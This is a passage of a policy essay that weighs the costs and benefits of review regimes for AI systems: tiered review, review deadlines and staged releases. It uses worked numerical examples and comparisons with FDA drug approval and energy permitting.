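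That is a strong argument against reviewing each model from scratch, but a weaker one against reviewing how a system is used, because much of that use stays the same when the software changes. The welfare office's assessment of what happens to a family whose payment stops for a month would still be correct after three updates. The assessors would need to measure the error rate again, which could take only days if they had kept their test cases.

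Because AI models are replaced quickly, holding back a bad one also means a shorter wait for the next. OpenAI's users waited about a month, whereas a city that rejects a flawed bypass may wait ten years for another.

The case for waiting depends on how many people a fast release reaches. The GPT-4o update could reach millions of people in the few days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, describes a week in summer 2026 when technology companies pulled AI features within days of launching them. These cases show that companies can act quickly on obvious problems. But a harm that develops slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, would not cause a public outcry in the first week, and the company might have replaced the model twice before anyone measured it.

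How long a review should take depends on the system. A short review makes sense for a feature that a company can withdraw in a day and whose faults would show at once. When the harm is slow, hidden or permanent, a quick withdrawal offers much less protection. A longer review is then easier to justify, provided that the extra time goes into tests that could reveal the harm.

### Reviewing only what is risky

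Tiering means matching the depth of review to the expected size of the harm. To estimate what it could save, we can consider 100 systems, of which 10 each have a 60 percent chance of causing a $400 million harm and the other 90 each have a 2 percent chance. As in the first example, each review costs $32 million, including the delay, and has a 40 percent chance of preventing the harm.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net result |
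| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review all 100 | $1,248 million | $3,200 million | −$1,952 million |
| Review the ten risky ones | $960 million | $320 million | +$640 million |
| Review only seven of the ten, because screening missed three | $672 million | $224 million | +$448 million |

Screening does far better here than reviewing everything, even if it misses three of the ten dangerous systems. The result would change if one of the missed systems could cause a much larger disaster.

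Drug approval provides some evidence for tiering. Under the FDA's usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For deadly cancers with no existing treatment, they calculated that the best threshold would be between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, so the usual standard was too strict for those patients, who have little to lose. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, the best threshold would be 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was too lax.

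OpenAI also uses tiers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes an OpenAI vice president as saying that its safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". But tiers require someone to estimate the risk before doing the review that would reveal it. A rule based on a model's capabilities would probably have put the GPT-4o update in a low tier, because it was a routine update to a model people already used. Companies also have a reason to aim for a lower tier, just as energy developers choose sites that need no federal permit, and in Canada's questionnaire a single point can be enough to reach one. Full reviews of some low-tier systems, chosen at random, would discourage this and show how often the screening was wrong.

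### Setting a deadline

In the original example, cutting the review from three months to one saves $20 million. The longer review has a 40 percent chance of preventing the harm, but the shorter one is better if its chance is above 15 percent, the point at which its expected benefit equals its $12 million cost (0.2 × 0.15 × $400 million). So a deadline can be worthwhile even if it makes a review much less likely to prevent the harm. For a $4 billion harm, the same cut would be a mistake if it lowered the chance of prevention by more than 2.5 percentage points.

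Carpenter and colleagues explain why officials may give too much weight to a deadline. Everyone can see when an agency is late, and Congress can punish it by cutting its budget, whereas a bad decision may not be discovered for years, if ever. Officials are therefore likely to grant approval on the last permitted day with some of the work unfinished.

Under an energy emergency that President Trump declared, US agencies now have 14 days to complete an environmental assessment and 28 days to complete a full impact statement for certain kinds of energy project, though not wind or solar. An agency can't survey migrating birds in 28 days unless the birds are passing through at the time. It could meet the deadline by relying on old data or by having the developer do the research in advance, but advance research only moves the delay to before the official period begins.

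The outcome when a review deadline passes probably matters as much as the deadline's length. If approval is automatic at the deadline, a company gains by answering questions slowly. A safer rule for severe harms would let the reviewer extend the deadline once, for a named test still under way, and require a published reason.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets some people use a system while its developer keeps looking for harm. How much this helps depends on whether the harm shows up immediately.

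A chatbot update that seriously harms one user in a million each week would harm 500 people a week if released to 500 million users. If the company took four weeks to notice the harm, a full release would harm 2,000 people in that time, while a release to 1 percent of users would harm 20. But if users reported each case at once and the company reacted after 20 reports, it would reach that number within seven hours of a full release. About 20 people would be harmed either way, so a four-week trial would delay the improvement for 99 percent of users without reducing the number of people harmed.

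The FDA does something similar when it grants accelerated approval, which lets patients have a promising drug while the company gathers more evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them full approval, 11 were withdrawn, and eight still had accelerated approval. The agency took some safety action on 69 percent of the drugs, usually by adding a warning, but only two left the market for safety reasons.

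The 69 percent is much higher than the figure for new drugs in general, about a third of which needed significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Part of the difference must come from what each study counted and from the diseases, since cancer drugs are often toxic and many patients accept that. The same review reports that drugs approved through faster routes were 3.5 times as likely to later receive the FDA's most serious warning. Early access may well have been worth the risk for a dying patient, but the public should expect more unforeseen harms from products that are released sooner.

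Half of the cancer drugs that needed a safety action got their first one more than 2.2 years after approval. A four-week AI trial can't reveal harms that take that long to appear, and most models will not stay in use for two years. To detect slow harms, someone would have to follow the same users from one model to the next.

A staged release can delay fewer of a model's benefits if developers start with the people who gain most. GovAI notes that in 2026 companies released several models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. If those organisations defend computer networks, they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. However, a trial among security experts would mainly test how well a model finds software flaws. Because these users are a poor sample of the public, developers would learn little about how teenagers, for example, might use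 it.
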